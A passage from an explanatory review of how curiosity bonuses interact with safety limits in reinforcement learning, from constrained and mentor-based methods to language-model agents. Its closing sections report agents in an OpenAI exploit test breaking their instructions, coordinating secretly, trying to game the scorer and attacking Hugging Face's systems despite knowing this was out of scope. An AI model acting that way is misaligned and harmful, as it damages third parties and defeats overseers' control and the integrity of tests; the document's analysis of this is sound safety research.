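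EIPO's advantage came mainly from games in which curiosity is a distraction. In games where the bonus helps, EIPO averaged 436 and the ordinary bonus 385, but the uncertainty in both averages was far larger than the difference between them. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error bonus. Pathak, who was not involved in the work, said in MIT News' *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity* that it would be interesting to see how such methods scale from games to real robots.

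Later methods have changed or dropped the standard that the curious policy must meet. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) simplifies the training and compares the curious policy with one trained on the designers' extra rewards instead of one trained on the task. That standard can be much lower. A robot that followed only its bonus would always enter the severe room and average 4 on the task, so the constraint would require a score of at least 4, where EIPO would require 10. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) has no such standard. It trains exploratory copies of a policy on the bonus for a few updates, then adjusts the starting policy so that those copies do well at the task after their updates.

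These methods rank curiosity below the task reward or make it serve that reward, but none ranks it below safety as such. If the reward penalizes damage too lightly, the agent will do damage for the sake of the task. For an agent with a curiosity bonus, EIPO does restore the argument for subordination, because curiosity can no longer outweigh the agent's other goals combined in the final policy. To protect one of those goals from the others, designers still have to give it its own limit or rank.

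### Taking turns

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, propose never adding the bonus to the reward at all. Their agent has one policy that seeks only reward and another that seeks only information, and it switches between them. If $R$ is the last reward, $E$ the value of the last piece of information and $\eta$ a threshold they call boredom, the agent seeks reward when

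$$R \ge E - \eta$$

and information otherwise. As it learns, $E$ shrinks, and in tasks like theirs it ends up seeking only reward.

They compared eight agents on simulated slot machines, and theirs matched or beat the rest. Its clearest advantage was on a task in which the best machine got worse for the first 20 tries before it improved. The others did little better than chance, because they stopped choosing that machine when its payouts fell. In a search for 20 hidden targets on a grid, their agent reached the maximum score sooner than one that added a bonus to its reward.

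None of these tasks could hurt the agent, but the rule looks dangerous in tasks that could. While the agent is seeking information, it ignores reward completely, so it would choose the most informative action however much damage that action caused. A large loss could even make it explore for longer. Peterson and Verstynen assume that the value of information is never negative, so the right-hand side of the rule can't fall below $-\eta$. If a robot had just lost 100, its last reward would be far below that, and it would keep exploring. Their rule also assumes that information and reward are equally important for survival, which is a reasonable hypothesis about animals but conflicts with putting safety first.

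### When the agent underestimates harm

A limit on harm works only if the agent can tell how much harm its actions will cause. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) show in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that agents trained under limits systematically underestimate that harm, and argue that this is a key reason they often break the limits during training.

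The bias arises because the agent looks for the action with the lowest estimated harm. Suppose a robot can take ten routes through a room, each with an expected damage of 10. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 3.8. A route with that estimate appears to meet a cap of 5, but its expected damage is twice the cap. The robot also uses the low estimate to evaluate the steps that led to that choice, so the error spreads to them.

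The multiplier still rises, because it responds to measured damage, but it now multiplies an estimate that is too low. With the bonus of 12, the robot gains 16 by entering. It expects only 3.8 in damage, so a multiplier of 1.6 no longer deters it, and the multiplier has to pass 4.2. In the training loop described above, that would take 17 rounds of entering instead of seven if the estimate stayed the same.

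Gao and colleagues checked for the bias in two established methods: constrained policy optimisation, which keeps each change to the policy small, and the three-part multiplier from control engineering. They calculated the true harm by averaging over 1,000 runs of the current policy and compared it with the agent's own estimate. Both methods consistently underestimated harm by a wide margin in several environments.

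Their remedy resembles a curiosity bonus in reverse. The agent keeps a memory of states in which it caused harm. It compares each new state it reaches with the ten most similar ones in memory, and the closer they are, the more it adds to its estimate of harm. A correction factor reduces the addition when the estimate is too high.

They tested this in eight simulated tasks, four in which a robot had to navigate and four in which it had to run without exceeding a speed limit. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and repeated this six times. The agents with the memory broke their limits much less often than the others and earned about as much reward or more. In the running tasks, the agents with the memory stayed within the limit throughout training, were as safe as agents trained with Sauté, and earned more reward.

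Making the agent more pessimistic about every state didn't work as well. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant added to every estimate, the agent earned less reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. A constant makes every state look worse by the same amount, so it doesn't help the agent tell the dangerous ones from the rest.

Even with the memory, Gao and colleagues prove only that harm after each update stays within an upper bound, which can exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the size of the update. The memory also starts empty and contains only harm that the agent has already caused. The researchers suggest filling it from existing records in fields such as driving, where collecting new examples of danger would be far too expensive.

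## How can an agent explore when it does not yet know what is dangerous?

An agent that learns what is harmful only by causing harm will exceed its limit before it knows which actions to avoid. In the training loop described earlier, a robot with a curiosity bonus entered the severe room in seven rounds before its multiplier rose enough to keep it out. Those entries may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital.

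*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Even if the designers gave the robot the right objective, with a large penalty for starting a fire, the penalty doesn't help if the robot has no experience of outlets and so doesn't expect a fire.

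Amodei and colleagues ask that the bad consequences of exploring not outweigh its long-term value, which still allows a large enough discovery to make up for harm. Much of the later work is stricter and aims to keep harm within a fixed limit from the start of learning.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that no algorithm can guarantee never to enter a trap in an arbitrary environment. The earlier choice between two identical doors shows why. Designers therefore have to give the agent something it has not learned for itself: a starting point they know is safe, a reason to expect new dangers to resemble known ones, or a competent mentor (a trusted person or policy that can take over decisions). Most methods rely on more than one of these.

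### Expanding a safe region

Suppose a robot moves along a line, and each position has a safety value that must not fall below 0. The value might be the robot's margin before it tips over. The robot starts at position 0, where it knows the value is 3. It also knows that the value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. In the worst case, the value falls by 1 per unit and reaches 0 at position 3, so every position up to 3 is safe.

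The robot goes to position 2 and gets a reading of 2, accurate to within 0.5. The true value there is at least 1.5, so every position up to 3.5 is safe. The robot can now take a reading anywhere in this larger region and repeat the process.

| Position | Reading | Lowest possible value there | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (exact) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

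After the last reading, the robot cannot go any further. The ground beyond position 5 may be safe, but the robot cannot rule out that the value drops below 0 immediately.

In general, let $l(y)$ be the lowest possible value at a position $y$ that the robot already counts as safe, $L$ the steepest possible slope, and $h$ the minimum safe value. The robot may go to position $x$ if, for some such $y$,

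$$l(y) - L\,|x - y| \ge h$$

How far the robot can safely go depends on $L$. If the value could really fall by 2 per unit, it might be −1 at position 2, and the robot would break its limit on its first trip. If the designers cautiously assumed a slope of 3, the robot could go only as far as position 1 at first. The robot can't tell from the reading at position 0 which slope is right.

The method also works only if the robot can detect danger before reaching it. A hillside gets steeper before it becomes too steep, so the robot's readings fall as it approaches the danger. The readings would not reveal a buried mine in time, because the ground one step away from it is like any other ground.

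### A rover on Mars

A real robot also has to be able to reach a safe place and leave it again. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) include both requirements in an algorithm for a planetary rover on a grid. The algorithm certifies a new cell only if the slope rule shows that the cell is safe, the rover can enter it from the region already certified, and the rover can return to that region through safe cells. A level ledge fails this test if the rover can drop onto it but can't climb back up.

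Curiosity determines where the rover takes its readings. The algorithm finds the certified cells from which the rover could step to a cell that might be safe but isn't yet certified. It then sends the rover to the edge cell where uncertainty is highest. Once uncertainty is low enough throughout the certified region, the rover pursues reward without leaving that region.

Murali and colleagues prove that the rover stays within the safety limit at every step with a probability the designers choose, such as 95 per cent. The proof assumes that the starting region is safe, that the designers know how fast safety can change from place to place, and that the rover knows exactly where each move will take it.

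In a simulation on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, the algorithm had no safety violations, while an earlier algorithm called SNO-MDP had one as it explored. Slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe and made up a sixth of the grid. A difference of one violation is too small to show that the new algorithm is safer, and neither had any on a smaller artificial grid. The new algorithm has a clearer advantage in computing time, which matters on a rover with a weak computer. It used 0.79 seconds of computing to explore, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. The tradeoff is that it expands the safe region more cautiously and needs more steps.

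### Curiosity inside the limit

A grid of cells doesn't suit a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore expands a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe places. The agent knows which outcomes count as harm, but it doesn't know how its actions lead to them. It learns a model that predicts the result of each action and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, so at any time many versions of the environment are still possible.

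Let $P(\pi)$ be the harm that a policy $\pi$ would cause on average in the worst of these versions, and $D(\pi, \pi')$ an upper bound on how much more harm $\pi$ could cause than $\pi'$. With a limit of $d$, the agent adds $\pi$ to its safe set if the set already contains some $\pi'$ for which

$$P(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

Here $D$ plays the same role as the slope in the line example. Suppose the limit is 5 and a familiar policy causes at most 3 units of harm. A bolder policy that could cause up to 1.5 more has a worst case of 4.5, so the agent may try it. A third policy that could cause up to 3 more has a worst case of 6, so the agent may not. If the agent then learns from practice that the familiar policy causes at most 1.8, the worst case for this third policy falls to 4.8 and the agent may try it too.

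For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task and chooses the policy in its safe set whose results it is most uncertain about. It then switches to whichever safe policy it expects to earn the most task reward.

In this design, no amount of curiosity can outweigh harm. Curiosity is the agent's only goal in the first stage, but the agent uses it only to choose among policies that have already passed the safety test, so multiplying curiosity by 1,000 would change nothing.

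The agent also needs curiosity to find the best safe policy. On the line, a robot that pursued only reward might settle for a small reward at position 1 and never take the reading at position 3 that would show it can safely collect a larger reward at position 4.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent keeps average harm within the limit throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. They assume that the designers can supply at least one safe initial policy, that the environment responds smoothly to actions, and that the model's uncertainty is accurate. For harder tasks, such as steering by camera, they use a practical variant of the algorithm and claim significantly fewer violations than other methods, but not zero violations.

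### A cautious policy in reserve

An agent may perform very badly if it ignores its task while it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores while doing its task and has a cautious policy to fall back on. Designers can train the cautious policy in a simulator or on recorded data, and it doesn't have to be good at the task.

Before each action, the agent adds the harm it has caused so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further harm if it took the action and then let the cautious policy take over. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over at once.

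Suppose the limit is 10 and a robot has already caused 4 units of harm. A shortcut followed by cautious driving would add at most 5, for a total of no more than 9, so the robot takes it. A riskier shortcut might add 7, for a total of 11, so the robot follows its cautious policy instead.

This agent adds a curiosity bonus to its task reward, so it may neglect the task to learn. But the bonus can't override the limit, because the safety check isn't part of that sum.

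The agent does much of its practice inside its own model of the environment, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. This teaches it to avoid triggering a takeover when it could safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit in every episode, and its total loss compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof makes the demanding assumption that, from any starting state, the cautious policy does no more harm than the best permitted policy would. For example, a cautious driver who never goes onto ice would still have to know what to do if the exploring policy had already put the car there.

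In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy had trained in a different environment from the one where the agent had to learn. The agent stayed within its limits throughout and did at least as well as the other methods that also stayed within them.

The researchers then trained a remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit during learning. But that limit applied to average cost, so the car could have hit a tyre occasionally without exceeding it.

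### Checking a plan against many guesses

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a set of randomly sampled models, each a complete guess about how the environment works. A policy must keep damage within the limit in every model, with a small margin for error. Suppose the limit is 6, the margin is 1, and three models predict damage of 2, 4 and 9. The average of 5 would be acceptable, but the agent rejects the policy because the third prediction is too high.

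The method works if at least one guess is close to the truth, even though the agent doesn't know which. If each guess has a one-in-1,000 chance of being close enough, the designers need nearly 3,000 guesses to be 95 per cent sure that at least one is. The proof can require a very large number of guesses. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply when fewer are used.

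They also replace the curiosity bonus with a minimum amount of expected information. The agent maximises its task reward among policies that are safe in every model and that it expects to meet this minimum. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets it, curiosity has no effect on the agent's choice. If no safe policy does, the agent stops exploring. Designers no longer have to decide how much information is worth in units of reward, but they still have to choose the minimum.

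In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent stayed within its limit throughout all five runs. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. In three runs with a real race car, the full method stayed safe, while checking only the average led to higher collision costs.

Vignola and colleagues' guarantee covers only the safe policies that the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe policies. If a walking robot could get from a slow, safe gait to a fast, safe one only through gaits that made it fall, it might never find the fast one. Both of these 2026 methods also return the agent to a starting position after each episode, so their guarantees don't cover an agent that has to learn without resets.

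### Simulators and shields

A simulator lets an agent learn what is harmful without causing real harm. The agent can put a simulated mop in a simulated outlet a thousand times and learn not to do it. But it learns only about the dangers that the simulator includes. If the programmers modeled the outlets but not the electricity, the agent would learn that putting a wet mop in an outlet is safe. A robot trained this way might then be more dangerous than one that had never seen an outlet.

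According to As and colleagues, real environments rarely match a simulator's assumptions exactly. In the 2026 methods, designers can use a simulator to find a safe starting policy if they allow for ways reality may differ. This relies less on the simulator than treating a policy as safe because it did well in simulation, but designers still have to know roughly how wrong the simulator could be.

A shield checks each action just before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces dangerous ones. The simplest kind uses a list of forbidden actions. Designers can add a shield to almost any learning algorithm, and a curiosity bonus can't override it, because the shield acts after the agent chooses an action.

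However, As and colleagues warn that such filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. An agent that finds a forbidden room interesting may keep walking up to the door and being turned back without learning anything. The designers also have to know what to put on the list. Amodei and colleagues similarly point out that designers who use penalties may not be able to identify every disruptive thing a robot could do. A list of single actions can also miss dangerous combinations, such as opening a gas tap and later lighting a match.

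A person could watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than their own method if the person can recognise every dangerous action, because it interferes little with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they doubt that people can always do this in complex environments. Someone may never take a certain dangerous series of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent begins it, in which case their own behaviour would be a safer guide than their vetoes.

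### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, Mentee, as an alternative to agents that are sure to learn the best behaviour and so run into disaster. When Mentee explores, it lets a mentor choose the action, and learns from both the choice and what happens next. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs.

Its formula for when to explore resembles that of Inq, the curious agent described earlier. For each number of steps $m$, Mentee calculates $I_m$, the information it expects to gain by following the mentor for that long. Each calculation contributes

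$$\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\, I_m\right\}$$

to its probability of handing over the next decision, where designers choose the constant $\eta$. Mentee adds up these contributions for all values of $m$, and includes recent values of $I_m$ as well as the current one. The total never exceeds 1.

The parameter $\eta$ controls how strongly curiosity affects the agent. Raising it makes Inq explore more, but makes Mentee ask for help more often. If a designer sets $\eta$ too high in Mentee, the agent will ask for help too often rather than explore recklessly.

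Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of asking goes to zero, and that its expected future performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's would be. As with Inq, the probability of asking falls because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's behaviour would turn out, so it will detect if its own plan is worse.

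The theorem doesn't limit the total number of requests for help. In the grid of traps where Inq and similar agents failed, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and the other agents, and it left about 7 per cent of its decisions to the mentor. At that rate, an agent driving a race car and making 60 decisions a second would ask for help about four times a second, which is far too often for a human mentor.

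The guarantee also covers only Mentee's exploration, which is as safe as the mentor. When Mentee isn't exploring, it can still destroy itself if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous action would bring a high reward. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) concerns a more cautious agent that also has a mentor. Pessimism in ActSafe's sense would mean judging an action by the worst result that still seems plausible, which would prevent some of these mistakes.

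### A careful mentor who is sometimes right

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent can do much better than its mentor if the environment is simple enough. Kosoy's agent knows that its environment is one of finitely many candidates, each with finitely many states. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there.

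The mentor must never take an unsafe action and must have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible reward, even if the mentor usually chooses badly. Suppose a guide crosses a marsh by a different safe path each day, and one path in ten is the quickest. Someone who follows the guide for long enough will see every path and can then take the quickest one every day, without leaving the paths the guide has used.

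The agent may need to watch the mentor many times. If the environment has 100 states and the mentor takes the best action one time in ten, the agent needs on average about ten demonstrations per state to see that action, or about 1,000 in all. The approach also relies on the agent returning to exactly the same state, which a robot with a camera almost never does.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

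An agent that never sees the same state twice has to judge whether a new state is similar to a familiar one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper by Plaut and others, presents an agent that uses this judgment to avoid catastrophe without calculating Bayesian probabilities for every possible environment. The agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches zero as the planned number of steps grows.

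That is much stronger than a small average chance of harm per step, because small risks add up, as they did with repeated pulls of the lever.

The earlier agent only had to avoid catastrophe, but the agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) must also earn reward. It starts with no knowledge of its environment, which may contain traps and infinitely many states, and nobody resets it after a mistake. At any step, it can ask the mentor to show what they would do in the current state.

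The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm that would work well if catastrophe were impossible, and it asks for help when a state is too different from those it has already learned about. This depends on local generalisation, the assumption that what the agent learns in one state also applies to similar states, but less reliably the more they differ.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's loss compared with the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, an agent that asked 100 times in its first 10,000 steps might ask only 1,000 times in its first million, so its requests would fall from 1 per cent of steps to 0.1 per cent, though it may never stop asking.

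This guarantee is stricter than Mentee's in how it treats traps. Mentee's, like asymptotic optimality, applies only from the agent's current position onwards, so a Mentee already in a trap can satisfy it. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and made all the decisions. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, every later step adds to its loss. They say that Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee, like Mentee's, applies only from the agent's current position.

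The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful, however. In Plaut and colleagues' bound, the total loss over $T$ steps grows in proportion to

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. To halve the average loss per step that the bound allows, the agent needs $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps. That is 16 times as many with one dimension, but about 4 million times as many with ten. An actual agent may do much better than this worst case, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

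The agent also has to judge similarity by features that distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. Thick and thin ice can look the same to a camera, so a robot that has watched its mentor walk safely across thick ice may treat thin ice as familiar and walk onto it without asking. A robot that also measured temperature or ice thickness would be more likely to notice the difference.

### Who teaches the mentor?

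An agent that copies a bad mentor can meet these guarantees and still do a lot of damage. If the mentor would walk onto the thin ice, the agent can do the same and still do no worse than the mentor. Cohen and colleagues therefore say designers should choose a mentor, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery, whom they trust to avoid the failure that worries them most.

They compare this to raising children. For years, parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are reversible: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the child grows up, she should know enough to tell which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

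Parents can do this partly because other people have already been hurt and passed on what they learned. An agent working with a new chemical, or in a place where nobody has been, may have no mentor who knows the dangers. It can still start with tiny quantities or short trips and expand from there, but this works only if the danger increases gradually enough for its instruments to detect it in time.

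## Do language-model agents put finding things out ahead of their limits?

Designers wrote the limits for the rover and the race car as numbers, so anyone could check how each algorithm treated curiosity and harm. Agents built on language models usually have no such numbers. A language model is a program that continues text, and developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, and letting it act repeatedly. Its priorities come from its training and the instructions in its prompt. Researchers usually can't find separate quantities inside it that represent curiosity and pain.

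Even if developers add a curiosity bonus during training, the model stops receiving it when training ends and keeps only the habits the bonus produced. A limit is often just a sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to use only one server, and how much it affects the model's behavior depends on how training taught the model to treat instructions. Researchers therefore have to infer an agent's priorities from its choices and the reasoning it writes as it works.

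### Points against stated pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine language models play a game. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt said the goal was to get as many points as possible, but that choosing 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain. A model could avoid the pain by giving up one point. The researchers described the pain either with a number from 1 to 10 or with words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran the game 50 times at each level. When they left the pain out, every model chose 3 every time.

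The researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices and looked for a threshold, the level of pain above which the model would choose 3 less than half the time. On the numbered scale, three models crossed a threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched most sharply. Its curve implies that if it chose 3 half the time at one level of pain, it would choose 3 only about 6 per cent of the time one level higher. For Command R+, the figure would be about 19 per cent.

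Other models behaved very differently, and some changed their behaviour with the wording.

| Model | Pain as a number | Pain in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switches at a threshold | Switches at a threshold |
| Command R+ | Switches at a threshold | Switches, but returns to 3 for "excruciating" pain |
| GPT-4o | Switches at a threshold | Grows more cautious, with no clear switch |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoids pain, and always from level 3 up | Avoids pain at every level |
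| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | Avoid pain at every level | Avoid pain at every level |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grows more cautious | Ignores pain |

A weighted sum of points and pain would produce a threshold above which the model avoids pain. Avoiding pain at every level could reflect either goal dominance or a large but finite weight on pain, because only one point was ever at stake. The researchers would have had to offer more points to tell the two apart.

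The results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced these models several times. They are also weak evidence of a lasting goal, because the pain existed only as a phrase in the prompt. Nothing happened to a model that chose 3, and the next prompt need not mention pain. A model with a lasting goal of avoiding pain should also not ignore it just because the prompt describes it in words instead of numbers.

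Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why some models always avoided the pain. When the prompt offered "extremely intense" pain, Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of the runs, and in one reply it objected to encouraging self-harm. This objection seems more like a rule about what to endorse than a wish to avoid being hurt. The researchers also point out that a model may represent how pain motivates people and use this to imitate them without being motivated by pain itself.

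The game didn't test curiosity either, since the model knew the result of every choice. A test more like the magic-trick experiments would offer the answer to a question instead of the extra point.

### Paying a language model to explore

Some developers have given language models a curiosity bonus because rewards are rare, the same reason others gave one to game-playing agents. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a model learning to reason typically earns a reward only for a correct final answer, not for the useful steps along the way.

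*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for writing answers that it found unlikely. If an answer $o$ to a question $q$ consists of $T$ pieces of text, the bonus is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each piece, given the question and what it had already written. A model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, so the method caps it at $|r|/\kappa$, where $r$ is the reward for the answer and designers choose $\kappa$.

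Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and $\kappa$ is 3. The bonus can then add at most a third of a point to a wrong answer, so it scores −0.67 at best, always less than a correct one. But the cap wouldn't necessarily keep the bonus from overriding a limit on harm. If designers subtracted 0.2 from a correct answer for breaking a rule, a large enough bonus could raise its score from 0.8 to about 1.07. A correct answer that kept the rule but earned no bonus would score only 1.

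Other methods change what counts as new or when they add the bonus. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) bases the bonus on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The bonus is large when an answer's numbers point in a direction that was rare among earlier answers, so it works rather like a count of how often each kind of answer has appeared. It doesn't need the extra neural networks that Pathak and colleagues' bonus and random network distillation require.

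*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds its bonus after the training algorithm has compared the answers. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question and only one is correct. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the correct answer scores 0.75 above it. Adding a bonus of 0.4 to one of the wrong answers before the comparison would raise the average to 0.35, and the correct answer would score only 0.65 above it. Adding the bonus afterwards keeps the correct answer's score at 0.75. However, the unusual wrong answer's score rises from −0.25 to 0.15, and training would still encourage it because that score is positive, so designers still have to keep the bonus small.

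These methods protect the reward for correct answers from the bonus, much as EIPO protects the task. Better scores on reasoning problems would show that the bonus had helped the model to reason, but researchers would have to measure separately whether it had also made the model more likely to break a rule to find something out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, language-model agents broke a limit on a large scale while looking for information. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and was told that it must use one specified weakness and would fail if it used any other approach. The test's creators estimated that using the specified weakness was impossible in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks.

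About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had turned off some safeguards for the test, and that most of the activity came from a research model it never meant to release.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI had let the three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning for six days. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Early accounts had instead said that the agents were looking for the answers. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July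 that they had been searching Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass.

The agents already had a general way to cheat, which Greenblatt (2026) says they developed within four hours. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers and would disqualify them. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. Given their mistaken belief, though, learning about the scorer seemed very valuable to them.

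The investigators used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. One agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to shared systems | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
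| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI judged that about 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and warn that the AI made mistakes elsewhere in their analysis. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives it.

### Curiosity or the score?

Perhaps the agents valued the information for its own sake. The label "opportunistic exploration" applied to 44 of the 100, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them but broadly hoped to find something interesting. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent had been mapping out what it could do. In a few cases, agents gave reasons that sound like terminal curiosity. One decided to develop a tool partly for its intellectual value, though it added that the tool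 might help another agent.

Vague exploration can still serve a goal. An agent that has run out of promising ideas may reasonably look anywhere it hasn't looked yet, like the person who digs at odd patches of ground because doing so has sometimes turned up something useful. Agents that expected to fail also had little score to lose by looking around.

The evidence that the score motivated the agents seems stronger. Their largest projects all aimed to get the scorer to accept their cheating. One agent that coordinated much of this work hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the test, and appeared to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

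Another agent planned a risky experiment on the scorer but called it off after estimating the benefit and the risk. It was already more than 90 per cent sure of what it needed to know. It thought the experiment would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might carry more than a 20 per cent risk of failing its task. An instrumentally curious agent should drop an experiment when the answer is worth less than the risk of getting it.

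OpenAI's account of earlier incidents supports the same conclusion. In May, an agent in training couldn't reach a file its task required, and left a note asking other agents to upload the file.

Some agents gave up their own chance of a good score, ending their runs early or risking a crash, to get information that only other agents could use. One that still had plenty of time left hesitated, but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero. Another had promised to run a risky experiment and tried to put it off, but apparently decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. Pursuing a high individual score doesn't explain this behavior well. These agents may have been pursuing the whole group's success, or following a habit of cooperation. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to work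 together in some settings.

The agents could also have started searching for information to earn rewards and then come to value the search itself. OpenAI says it trained the research model during a period when agents could already use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet. If searching beyond their limits sometimes earned those agents a reward, training would have reinforced it. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour, and the published version of their report omits some details of how OpenAI trained and used the model.

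### Experiments that could tell them apart

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. They thought the answers alone wouldn't earn them a pass, so they had a reason other than curiosity to continue.

A better test would check whether an agent keeps exploring when doing so can't improve its score. In a sealed simulation, researchers could convince the agent that it had already passed and that nothing it did could change its score, then leave it with time and unexplored files. An agent that wanted information only for its own score should stop looking. If it continued, it might be searching to help other agents, so researchers could repeat the test with no other agents to help.

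Researchers could also offer the agent a choice between a dull fact about the scorer and a surprising fact irrelevant to any task. An agent pursuing a high score would choose the dull fact. They could also vary the risk of failing the task to measure how much score the agent would give up for the surprising fact.

To find out where the priority came from, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without a reward for exploring and compare them. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate what motives drove their most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. This will be difficult for the July attack because OpenAI deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run new experiments on it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

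### A limit the agents understood

The agents generally knew they were exceeding their instructions. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The limit didn't take priority, whether the agents valued the information itself or wanted it for the score. Curiosity outweighed the limit in the first case, while in the second the wish to pass did, and curiosity was only the means. The argument for subordination would hold in the second case, because exploring served a goal the agents already had, but this did nothing to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

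A weak limit is easy to outweigh when obeying it makes a task impossible. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and an agent is sure to fail if it obeys its instructions. If breaking them gives it a one-in-50 chance of passing, it gains 0.02 on average, and an expected penalty below 0.02 won't deter it. A rule that ranked above the score would hold whatever the chance of passing.

Some limits did affect the agents' behaviour. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using access it had obtained illegitimately, but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. An agent also asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent obeyed.

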